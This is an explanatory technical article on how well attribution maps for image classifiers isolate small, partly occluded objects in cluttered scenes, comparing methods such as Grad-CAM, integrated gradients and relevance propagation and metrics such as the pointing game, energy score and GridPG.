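# How well attribution maps isolate small, partly hidden objects in crowded images

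## What an attribution map shows, and why small objects are hard to isolate

An attribution map gives each pixel, or small square of pixels, in an image a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output of a model. Researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap over the image, and many papers call it a saliency map or an importance map. People use these maps to check what a model relied on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People could see this from a map with high scores on the snow, but not from the class labels alone.

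It is harder to tell whether a model relied on one small object in a crowded picture than on something that fills much of it, such as snow. Consider a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a room. A clock on the wall fills a 28 by 28 pixel square, about 1.6 percent of the image. A person in a hat covers part of the clock, and furniture takes up much of the rest of the picture. If a classifier gives "clock" a high score, an attribution map for that score should show whether the clock produced it, but in practice much of the attribution may fall on the hat.

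### From photograph to class score

The network receives the photograph as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image classifier is a function that turns these numbers into a score for each class in its list, such as "clock" or "hat". It computes the scores through many layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by weights learned in training, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A final step called softmax often converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

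A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with large values where the filter's pattern appears, and these grids generally become coarser in deeper layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes how a vision transformer divides the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token) that carries its position, and adds an extra classification token. In the attention layers, every token takes in information from the others, and the model then computes the class scores from the classification token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the image of the room becomes a grid of 14 by 14 patches, and the clock touches between four and nine of them.

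Explaining a score means choosing one output, the target, and working out which parts of the image account for its value. The map can change with the target. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used a picture of a cat and a dog, and their map for "tiger cat" marked the cat while their map for "boxer" marked the dog. The target can also be a wrong answer. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) asked why a network had found a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" marked a black sheep.

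The output that an attribution map explains doesn't have to be a class score. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, mention the box that an object detector draws, and the score that CLIP, a family of models, gives for how well an image and a text match. Petsiuk and colleagues also explained single words of a generated caption, with one map for "horse" and another for "carriage".

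Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of the input value $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents absence. For images, a black picture is a common baseline. The definition does not specify how to calculate each contribution. Wang and colleagues point out that there is one prediction but as many unknowns as input features, so infinitely many ways of dividing the score would add up correctly. Every method therefore adds its own rule for choosing among them.

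There is also no agreement on what a good map should show. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, say it is unclear whether a map should contain all the pixels of the object or only the few places that determined the label. For the clock, a good map could mark the whole visible dial or just the hands.

### How the methods compute a map

Papers classify attribution methods differently. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses three categories, while *Playing the network backward* (2026) separates gradients, class activation maps, relevance propagation, masking and attention maps.

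Gradient methods measure how fast the target score changes when a pixel value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel, and the simplest map takes the largest absolute rate among the three colours. A rate at a single point can miss something the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x=0$. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

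$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, however, the factor in front of the integral is zero for a black pixel, so if the hat in the room is truly black, its pixels score zero. Wang and colleagues note that the method then fails to highlight the body of a black object.

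Class activation maps work from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. The original method, CAM, needs a network that averages each feature map over all positions and feeds the averages straight into the class scores; the classifier's own weights then serve to combine the feature maps. Grad-CAM drops that requirement. It takes the gradient of the target score with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$, averages those gradients into one weight $\alpha_k$, and forms

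$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU discards negative cells, which Selvaraju and colleagues expect to belong to other categories in the image. The resulting map is the same size as the feature maps, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network they tested, and interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Variants mostly change the weights. Eshghi and colleagues describe Score-CAM, which masks the image with each enlarged feature map and uses the resulting score as that map's weight. They also describe LayerCAM, which weights every location separately and can therefore use finer, shallower layers. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes ODAM, a method for object detectors that uses the gradients of a detection to produce a map for one object.

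Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the target score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance (its share of the score) among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass (activation times weight). If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer. A positive pixel score is evidence for the class, and a negative one is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues state that conserving the total does not determine a unique answer, so relevance propagation is a set of constraints that several rules satisfy.

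Masking methods alter the image and record what happens to the output. The oldest version slides a blank square across the image. RISE multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks (4,000 for VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet50). *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's RISE score as the mean prediction when that pixel is included. To make each mask, RISE randomly turns the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off, enlarges the grid with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. On a 224-pixel image, each cell is 32 pixels wide, slightly wider than the clock.

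*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) searches for a good mask instead of sampling many. For a fixed area, an optimiser finds the smooth region that keeps the target score highest when everything else is blurred. The method repeats this for several areas and keeps the smallest region that preserves the original score. A reversed version looks for the region whose removal lowers the score most. The smallest area tested was 5 percent of the image, or about 2,500 pixels in the room photograph, which is more than three times the clock's area.

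Attention-based maps use a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. One option is to display the classification token's weights in a single layer. Attention rollout combines the layers: it averages each layer's weight matrix over its attention heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the information each token carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Chefer and colleagues observe that rollout gives the same result for an image whatever class one wants to explain, because the calculation doesn't include a target. A picture of a room would therefore get the same map for "clock" and "hat". Chefer and colleagues' own method also multiplies the matrices, but first weights each one by the target's gradients and relevance and drops the negative values. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) takes an approach closer to Grad-CAM and applies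 it to CLIP. It weights the vectors inside an attention layer by gradients and by a loosened form of the attention weights to produce a map for one pairing of image and text.

### Small size, clutter and partial occlusion

The room photograph combines small size, clutter and partial occlusion, but each can occur without the others. A little clock on a bare wall is only small, a shelf of large objects in full view is only cluttered, and a clock that fills the frame behind a lamp post is only partly hidden. *Salient Objects in Clutter* (2021), a benchmark for finding the most conspicuous objects in a scene, treats small objects and occlusion as separate attributes and reports results for each. A reader could not tell from a bad map of the room alone which of the three difficulties caused it.

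Small objects are hard to isolate largely because of limited resolution. On a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map, the clock has the area of about three cells out of 196, and enlarging the map makes it smoother without adding detail. Each cell's value also depends on a region of the input wider than the square beneath it, called the receptive field, and *FAME* (2026) reports that in deeper networks this region is much larger than CAM-based methods assume. The value of a cell directly over the clock may therefore reflect the hat. Gradient maps avoid the coarse grid by scoring every pixel, but Wang and colleagues describe visual noise as a prevalent problem with them, and the clock's 784 pixels are easy to lose in noise.

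In a crowded image, even a high-resolution map can mark the wrong object if the attribution method gives nearly the same map whichever object is the target. Chefer and colleagues say that many methods do this in practice, even on images with several objects. On the cat-and-dog picture, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a gradient method, gave very similar maps for the two animals. Clutter can also cause the model itself to make mistakes. *LOCL* (2022) shows recognition methods that pair an apple with the right attribute in a simple picture but fail on an apple in a more cluttered one. This is evidence about models and not directly about maps, but it is a reason to read maps with caution. When a map highlights something next to the target, the method may be wrong, or the model may really be using that part of the image, as perhaps with the water around a boat in *What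 You See is What You Classify* (2022).

When the clock is partly hidden, the photograph has no pixels of the hidden part for a map to score, and the model has to recognise the clock from what remains. The object in front has its own class, and its pixels directly border the visible part of the clock. *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (2021) gives the example of a table partly hidden by clutter, which can distract a model that averages its features over the whole image.

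The word "occlusion" can be confusing here because it is also an established name for a masking method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) lists "occlusion sensitivity analysis" among the early attribution techniques, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, call the sliding-square method "Occlusion". Partial occlusion is part of the photographed scene, such as a person standing in front of a clock, whereas masking is a change an experimenter makes to the finished image and can compare with the original. Masking the person does not reveal the clock, because it only replaces the person with a grey or blurred patch. The patch can also mislead the model. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier shown an oval piece of image on a plain canvas may label it "balloon".

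### Two senses of robustness

A map of the clock is robust, in the sense used here, if its high scores stay on the clock when it shrinks, when other objects surround it, or when one of them covers part of it. Much of the literature instead uses the word for stability under tiny changes to the input. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that alter pixels imperceptibly and leave the prediction unchanged, yet produce a dramatically different map. Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM robust to adversarial images, which are altered to fool the classifier. A map that is stable under all such changes could still highlight the hat instead of the clock, and a map that isolates the clock well could change greatly when an attacker adjusts a few pixel values.

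## How the position of a map is scored

To judge whether a map's high scores lie on the clock, a researcher needs an independent record of where the clock is. Image datasets provide this as a box around each object or an outline that follows its edge. The clock's 784 pixels are the area of its square box, but a round dial would fill only about 616 of them. Scoring with the box would therefore count attribution on the wallpaper in the corners as attribution on the clock. *Playing the network backward* uses outlines for this reason. A box can also include whatever stands in front of the object.

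### Three scores

Let $A(p)$ be the map's score at pixel $p$, and let $M$ be the set of pixels inside the object's box or outline.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to test how well a map tells one class from another. It uses only the highest point of the map:

$$\text{hit if } \arg\max_p A(p) \in M, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

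*There and Back Again* (2020) calculates the accuracy for each class and then takes the mean, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The energy score uses the whole positive part of the map. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, a study of attribution for video models, define it as the fraction of positive attribution inside the object's box:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} \max(A(p), 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(A(p), 0)}$$

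To measure overlap, a researcher first picks a threshold $t$ and keeps the region $B$ of pixels that score at least $t$. Intersection over union (IoU) then compares that region with the object:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

It is 1 when the two regions match exactly and 0 when they share no pixels.

The pointing game, the energy score and the IoU can give different results for the same map. Suppose a map for "clock" puts 30 percent of its positive score on the clock, which covers 784 pixels, and 70 percent on a hat beside it, which covers 3,136 pixels, with each share spread evenly. Each clock pixel scores higher than each hat pixel because the hat's share is spread over four times as many pixels. The pointing game therefore counts a hit, although most of the score lies on the hat. The energy score is 0.30. The IoU depends on the threshold. At half the maximum, the region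 includes both objects and the IoU is 0.20, but at 60 percent of the maximum, only the clock remains and the IoU is 1.

A map with one bright pixel on the clock's minute hand and zeros everywhere else counts as a hit and gets a perfect energy score, but its IoU is 1/784. A map of the whole dial therefore gets a higher IoU than a map of just the hands.

A low energy score also doesn't show where the rest of the attribution went. Attribution outside the object can fall on bare wall as well as on neighbouring objects, so the total outside the object doesn't measure leakage onto neighbours. The grid pointing game (GridPG) avoids this problem by surrounding the target with tiles from other classes.

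### The effect of object size

A uniform map, with the same positive score at every pixel, has an energy score equal to the object's share of the image. This chance level is 1.6 percent for the clock and 50 percent for a sofa that fills half the image. A map that puts 40 percent of its positive score on the clock therefore scores about 26 times chance, while a map that puts 60 percent on the sofa scores only 1.2 times chance, even though its raw score is higher.

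Dividing by chance has a drawback of its own, because the ratio can reach 64 for the clock but only 2 for the sofa. Another option is to rescale the score. If $a$ is the object's share of the image, then

$$\frac{E - a}{1 - a}$$

is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map that lies entirely on the object. The clock's map gets 0.39 on this scale and the sofa's gets 0.20. The clock's map still comes out ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

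The pointing game depends on object size in the same way, since a randomly chosen point hits the clock 1.6 percent of the time. Any tolerance for near misses also matters more for small objects. If a scorer accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the box, the clock's target area would more than quadruple, from 784 to 3,364 pixels, while the target area of a sofa across the lower half of the picture would grow by about 13 percent.

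The difficulty with IoU is the threshold. Trędowicz and colleagues keep the top 25 percent of the map. On the room photograph, that region would be 12,544 pixels, so the best possible IoU for the clock would be 0.06, even if the region covered the clock completely. The sofa could reach 0.5. A fixed threshold makes IoU almost useless for very small objects unless the researcher also reports the highest possible score.

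### Pointing at objects in PASCAL VOC and COCO

Most pointing-game results come from PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. Zhang and colleagues also defined a "difficult" subset of each. According to *There and Back Again*, an image belongs to the subset for a given class if it meets two conditions:

- the marked areas for that class (boxes in VOC, outlines in COCO) add up to less than 25 percent of the image;
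- at least one other object class is present.

This definition of difficulty is loose. A quarter of a 224 by 224 image is 16 times the area of the clock, which means many "difficult" targets are not small. The other object may also be on the far side of the image from the target. The subset is a better guide to small and crowded objects than the full dataset, but a method could score high on it and still fail on objects the size of the clock.

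*Playing the network backward* notes that Excitation Backprop, the method Zhang and colleagues tested with this game, is a special case of relevance propagation. Excitation Backprop gives a share of the relevance only to inputs with positive weights, so inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −2 receive three quarters, one quarter and nothing.

A neuron that responds to large animals may support both "elephant" and "zebra", so the plain method can highlight the wrong animal. Zhang and colleagues show an elephant map that also highlights a zebra in the same picture. Their contrastive version adds an artificial "non-elephant" output, whose weights are the elephant weights with the signs reversed. It subtracts the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map and keeps the positive values. Neurons that support both outputs cancel, so the map marks the elephant more clearly.

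In 2019, Fong and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 VOC images and about 50,000 COCO images. They reimplemented the older methods, including both versions of Excitation Backprop, and compared them with their own extremal perturbations, which search for the smallest region that preserves the target score. These are their percentages for ResNet50, a convolutional network:

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
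|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| Gradient | 72.3 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| Excitation Backprop | 84.4 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 43.9 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 90.7 | 82.1 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| RISE | 86.4 | 78.8 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.9 | 78.7 | 56.5 | 51.5 |

The first row is a baseline that uses no model and always points at the middle of the picture. It is right 69.6 percent of the time on the full VOC set, because photographers tend to put their subject there. The plain gradient scores less than 3 points higher. DeConvNet, another method that works backwards through the network, scored 68.6 percent, slightly below the baseline.

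The maps improve on the centre point by a wider margin on COCO than on VOC, although the raw percentages are higher on VOC. The best result is 2.7 times the centre score on difficult COCO images and 1.3 times on the full VOC set. The maps therefore carry information about where the smaller objects are, but the best method still missed nearly half of the difficult COCO targets. Some of those misses may be due to the classifier rather than the map. *There and Back Again* explains that the test produces a map for every object class present in the image, even if the classifier failed to recognise it.

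The ranking also depends on the network. With the older VGG16, extremal perturbations scored highest on VOC (88.0 percent on all images and 76.1 percent on difficult ones), while Grad-CAM scored highest on COCO (54.2 and 49.0 percent). On difficult COCO images, the contrastive step raised Excitation Backprop's score from 32.8 to 44.3 percent with VGG16 and from 43.9 to 53.6 percent with ResNet50. This is good evidence that part of plain Excitation Backprop's error came from neurons that several classes share.

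Fong and colleagues' method produces masks of only zeros and ones, which have no single highest point, so they had to adapt it for the pointing game. They computed masks of four sizes, added them together and blurred the sum, with a blur width (standard deviation) of 9 percent of the image's shorter side. The masks covered 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the image for VOC, and 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent for COCO, which has smaller objects. Both sets include masks smaller than 5 percent, the minimum in their other experiments.

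On the room photograph, a mask of 1.8 percent would cover 903 pixels, which is close to the size of the clock. But the blur width would be about 20 pixels and the clock is only 28 pixels wide, so the larger masks could still move the peak to the hat. Choosing the mask sizes also relies on knowing how big the objects in a dataset usually are, which someone trying to explain one unfamiliar photograph may not know.

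### Ties and coarse maps

The pointing game assumes that a map has one highest pixel, but in many maps hundreds of pixels tie for the maximum. LIME and KernelSHAP, two masking methods, divide the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar pixels. They hide different combinations of superpixels and use the changes in the output to give each superpixel a single score, so every pixel in the top superpixel ties for the maximum. Quantus, a software library for testing attribution maps, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object.

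*Playing the network backward* (2026) measures how much this rule helps. It rescores each map in two ways, using 565 images from ImageNet-S with outlined objects. The first picks one pixel at random from those tied for the maximum. The second averages each map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels before finding the highest point, so that all methods have the same resolution. The results below are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, LRP-γ is a form of relevance propagation that boosts positive weights, and AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation to transformers.

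| Method | Tied pixels (median) | Any tied pixel | One random tied pixel | Same 16-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

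KernelSHAP ranks first under the usual rule, but LRP-γ ranks first under both alternatives. On the common grid, LIME drops from second to sixth of these seven methods. The superpixel methods' advantage therefore came largely from how the test handles ties.

The tie rule is especially generous for an object as small as the clock. A top region of 1,031 pixels is larger than the clock, so a random pixel from it would land on the clock at most 76 percent of the time. Under the usual rule, the region would count as a hit even if it covered most of the hat and touched only one pixel of the clock.

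Pooling helps the fine-grained maps, partly because it removes isolated peaks. On VGG16, LRP-γ rose from 0.692 to 0.908, which suggests that its highest pixel often lay just off an object that the map had marked well. But pooling also makes the target easier to hit. Chefer and colleagues' maps have one value per patch, and their score is the same before and after pooling, which implies that a cell still counts when any part of it lies on the object. The clock touches between four and nine cells of a 14 by 14 grid, so a random cell would hit it 2.0 to 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a random pixel. Using the same grid for every method makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that any of them can locate the clock to within a few pixels.

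The same study reports the share of each map inside the object's outline. This measure resembles the energy score but takes absolute values first, so evidence against the class also counts. KernelSHAP had the highest pointing score, but only 0.565 of its map fell on the object. A superpixel map can peak in the right place and still spread much of its score over the rest of the image. The study's own method, a variant of relevance propagation that follows the strongest paths through the network, reached 0.711, but its pointing score of 0.825 was lower than KernelSHAP's.

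### A fixed central map as a control

Trędowicz and colleagues found a similar disagreement in video. They explained the predictions of VideoMamba, a video classifier that processes patches one after another and updates a running internal state. Their method, READ, splits the final state into what each patch added, reduced by the decay at every later step. It then estimates how much each patch's contribution supports the target class and lowers the patch's score if different parts of the network disagree on it. They compared READ mainly with MambaLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to the same kind of model.

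The comparison used 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. Trędowicz and colleagues added two controls that use neither the model nor the target: a random map and a fixed map centred on the frame. For the small version of VideoMamba, the scores were:

| Map | Pointing | IoU of top 25 percent | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | not reported |
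| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

MambaLRP has the higher pointing score and READ has the higher energy score. This held for all three model sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one network. One possible reason, which Trędowicz and colleagues do not test, is that READ concentrates its attribution on fewer frames. The pointing score gives every annotated frame equal weight, including frames where the map is almost empty and its highest point means little. Those frames would barely affect an energy score that adds up attribution over the whole clip.

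The fixed central map matches integrated gradients and beats Layer-CAM at pointing, and its IoU is only 0.01 below READ's. Without this comparison, a pointing score of 0.70 might look like evidence that integrated gradients had found the objects. A clock high on a wall would be a fairer test in this respect, because a central map would miss it.

The control also shows that localisation scores don't measure whether a map changes with the target class. Trędowicz and colleagues compared each method's map for the predicted class with its map for the runner-up. The correlation was 0.45 for READ, 0.70 for MambaLRP and necessarily 1.00 for the fixed central map, which is the same for every class. MambaLRP had the best pointing score even though its maps for the two classes were often very similar.

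These results mostly concern large targets. The random map's energy score of 0.49 implies that the boxes cover about half of the frame, so READ's 0.86 is roughly 1.8 times chance. On the clock, the same score would be 55 times chance. The boxes mark both hands and objects, and a peak on either counts as a hit, so a map could score well throughout this test without separating a small object from the hand that holds it.

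## Leakage from neighbouring objects and how it is measured

Leakage is the fraction of a map's positive score that falls on objects other than the target. The map described earlier, with 30 percent of its positive score on the clock and the rest on the hat, has a leakage of 0.70. The map may still be right, because a classifier can use a hat to recognise a clock.

The same attribution map could come out for two classifiers that use different evidence to give the room photograph a clock score of 10. One responds only to the dial. The other learned from pictures of hallways, where clocks often hang above hats and coats, so the dial adds 3 points and the hat adds 7.

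A correct map for the dial-only classifier would lie entirely on the clock, so the whole 0.70 is map error, meaning leakage that the explanation method produced although the model did not use the neighbour. For the hallway classifier, the map is correct, and the 0.70 is context use, meaning the model's reliance on the hat. A map with no leakage would be wrong for this classifier because it would omit the hat, which contributed 7 of the 10 points.

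A single map can contain both context use and map error. If the hat adds 2 of the 10 points and the map still puts 70 percent of its attribution there, 20 of those percentage points are context use and 50 are map error. This subtraction works only because the contributions in the example are known and add up. In a real network, nobody knows the correct split, and covering the hat may not settle it because, as Rao and colleagues note, the covering patch can affect the output. Researchers have therefore built test images, and later altered networks, to limit which regions could have contributed.

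### Tiled images

The grid pointing game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, joins several photographs into one image of $n \times n$ tiles. Each photograph shows a different class. Rao and colleagues use only photographs that the model classifies correctly on their own with a confidence of at least 0.99, so that each tile contains strong evidence for its own class and, they expect, little for the others. If $T$ is the set of pixels in the target's tile and the lower sum runs over the whole grid, the score of a map $A$ is

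$$\text{GridPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in T} \max(A(p), 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(A(p), 0)}$$

*How to Probe* (2025) gives the same definition, the fraction of positive attribution in the correct cell.

In a 2 by 2 grid of a clock, a hat, a dog and a car, the map for "clock" might have a total positive attribution of 6 on the clock tile, 2 on the hat, 1.5 on the dog and 0.5 on the car. The score is the clock tile's share of the total, 6/10 or 0.60. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map on an n by n grid scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 here. A method that produces the same map for every target also averages 0.25 over the four targets, however sharp the map looks, because the four shares add up to 1.

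GridPG is the energy score computed over a tile instead of the object's box. Every target has the same chance level, so object size no longer distorts the comparison. The tile also includes the object's background, so the score doesn't drop when a model uses the wallpaper behind the clock. But the test is much coarser than the problem in the room photograph. The target region is a quarter of the image, nothing overlaps it, and a map that covers the whole clock tile evenly scores as well as one that isolates the dial.

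GridPG also doesn't fully separate errors in the map from the model's use of context. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two different kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network recognises each dog correctly in its own image, but in the grid, features of the lower-right dog affect the score for the upper-left one. A map for the upper-left dog that marks both animals loses points, although it may describe the model correctly. The high confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because two classes can share features even when the network recognises each one confidently in its own photograph.

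### Disconnecting the tiles

To remove the ambiguity, Rao and colleagues changed the network instead of the picture. In ordinary GridPG, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, the network scores every position of the resulting feature maps, and it pools these into one score per class. Any tile can therefore influence any score. Their test DiFull, for "fully disconnect", works as follows:

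1. Pass each tile through the convolutional layers separately, so that no filter ever covers parts of two tiles.
2. Give each tile its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns feature maps into class scores. Each head receives only its own tile's feature maps.
3. Take the target score from one head, compute a map for it over the whole grid, and apply the GridPG formula.

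If the target is "clock" in the top-left head, the other three tiles cannot affect its score, so any attribution on them is an error in the map. Rao and colleagues also place a second picture of the target class in the bottom-right tile. A method that highlights everything resembling a clock, whether or not the model used it, will mark this tile too.

DiPart disconnects the tiles only partially, keeping the separate heads but letting the convolutional layers process the whole grid together. Near a border, the top-left head can receive some information from the neighbouring tiles, as it would in a normal network. The results are close to those for DiFull, and the gradient methods add only a narrow band of attribution around the target tile.

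The 2022 tests used two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended them to deeper ones, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and found the same pattern. They computed 2,000 maps per method for each test and read each method at three depths: the input image, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. On DiFull, the methods behaved as follows:

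| Method | Attribution on impossible tiles |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, input × gradient | Almost none at any depth |
| Relevance propagation | Almost none at any depth in the version tested |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | All tiles at the input; mainly the repeated class at the final layer |
| Layer-CAM | Almost none at any depth |
| Sliding square | Almost none at the input, slightly more at deeper layers |
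| RISE | Substantial at every depth |

Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently.

Grad-CAM's failure at the final layer follows from its formula. Suppose a feature map responds to clocks and has the value 5 on the top-left and bottom-right tiles. Only the top-left tile is connected to the target score, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 on the other three tiles. Grad-CAM averages these gradients into one weight of 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it. Both clocks therefore receive 1.25, although the bottom-right one had no influence on the score. Layer-CAM multiplies the value at each location by the gradient at that location, which gives 5 for the connected clock and 0 for the other. In an ordinary photograph, Grad-CAM's averaging could highlight a round hat if the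 feature map responds to round things, even if the network used that feature only at the clock.

The gradient of a score with respect to a disconnected tile is exactly zero, so gradient methods get near-perfect results on DiFull almost automatically, which makes those results less impressive. DiFull also cannot test whether attribution inside the target tile is correct. Rao and colleagues call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

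Relevance propagation can produce different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function but have different internal structures. Rao and colleagues show that one could build an equivalent network in which pixels with no influence on the score receive high relevance. The method's good result on DiFull therefore depends partly on how the tested networks were implemented.

### The depth at which a method reads the network

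Grad-CAM normally starts from the final convolutional layer and explains only the short stretch from there to the class score. Integrated gradients normally explains the entire network, from the pixels up. A direct comparison of their maps therefore mixes the quality of the method with the difficulty of the task. Rao and colleagues' multi-layer comparison, ML-Att, splits the network into two functions at a chosen layer:

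$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

It treats everything up to that layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$, as preprocessing and applies each method only to the rest, so all methods explain the same part of the network. Interpolation then enlarges their maps to the grid's full 448 by 448 pixels.

Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage on GridPG in this comparison. At the input, the gradient methods placed positive attribution nearly as often outside the target tile as inside it. At the final layer, integrated gradients and input × gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly everywhere except near the final layer, and its median score at the input was below the 0.25 of a uniform map. Rao and colleagues found these trends across seven convolutional networks. Grad-CAM's usual advantage over gradient methods in separating objects is therefore largely due to the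 layer at which it is computed.

Relevance propagation was the exception and scored highly at every depth, but this depended on the parameter $\gamma$, which controls how much extra weight positive contributions receive on the way back to the pixels. Localisation was poor with values up to 0.01, especially at the input, and good with higher values. Rao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the suppression of negative contributions in the backward pass, which preserves the final layer's division into positive and negative regions down to the image. GridPG counts only positive attribution, so maps that preserve this division score higher. However, these maps leave out the evidence against the class that intermediate layers computed, so a method that ignores part of the computation can score higher than one that includes it.

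Blurring the maps had a similar effect. Rao and colleagues smoothed the input-level maps of integrated gradients with a Gaussian kernel 257 pixels wide, and on the VGG networks the smoothed maps beat Grad-CAM at its best layer. The gain makes sense for tiles 224 pixels wide, because the blur averages out noise and leaves most of the attribution inside the tile. But it would spread most of a small object's attribution onto its surroundings. The kernel's standard deviation is about 64 pixels, more than twice the width of the clock, so a single bright point in the middle of the clock would keep only about 3 percent of its attribution on the clock. A step that makes small objects impossible to isolate can therefore still produce a good GridPG score.

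An average score also doesn't show how often a method fails badly. To show this, Rao and colleagues use AggAtt (aggregate attribution). They sort all of a method's maps for one tile position by localisation score and divide them into six bands (the best 2 percent, the next 3, two bands of 45 percent, then 3 and 2 percent). They then average the maps in each band into one picture, which is possible because the target tile is always in the same place. On GridPG, every method localised poorly in its lowest band. When input × gradient and Grad-CAM failed there, they often marked tiles with features that fitted the target class, as with the two dogs. Rao and colleagues conclude that in many of these apparent failures, the map may be marking features the model really used.

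### GridPG on vision transformers

Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, report GridPG scores for vision transformers, along with a new method of the same name. DAVE starts from the observation that the gradient of a transformer layer has two parts. A simple case is the function $f(x) = x\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a factor that depends on the input. Its derivative is

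$$f'(x) = \phi(x) + x\,\phi'(x)$$

$\phi(x)$ is the factor the layer applied to this input. $x\,\phi'(x)$ describes how that factor would change if the input changed slightly, and it can be large and unstable. DAVE keeps only the applied factor, for attention weights as well as for simpler operations. It repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image with small rotations, shifts, flips and added noise. It then realigns the results with the original image, averages them and multiplies the average by the pixel values.

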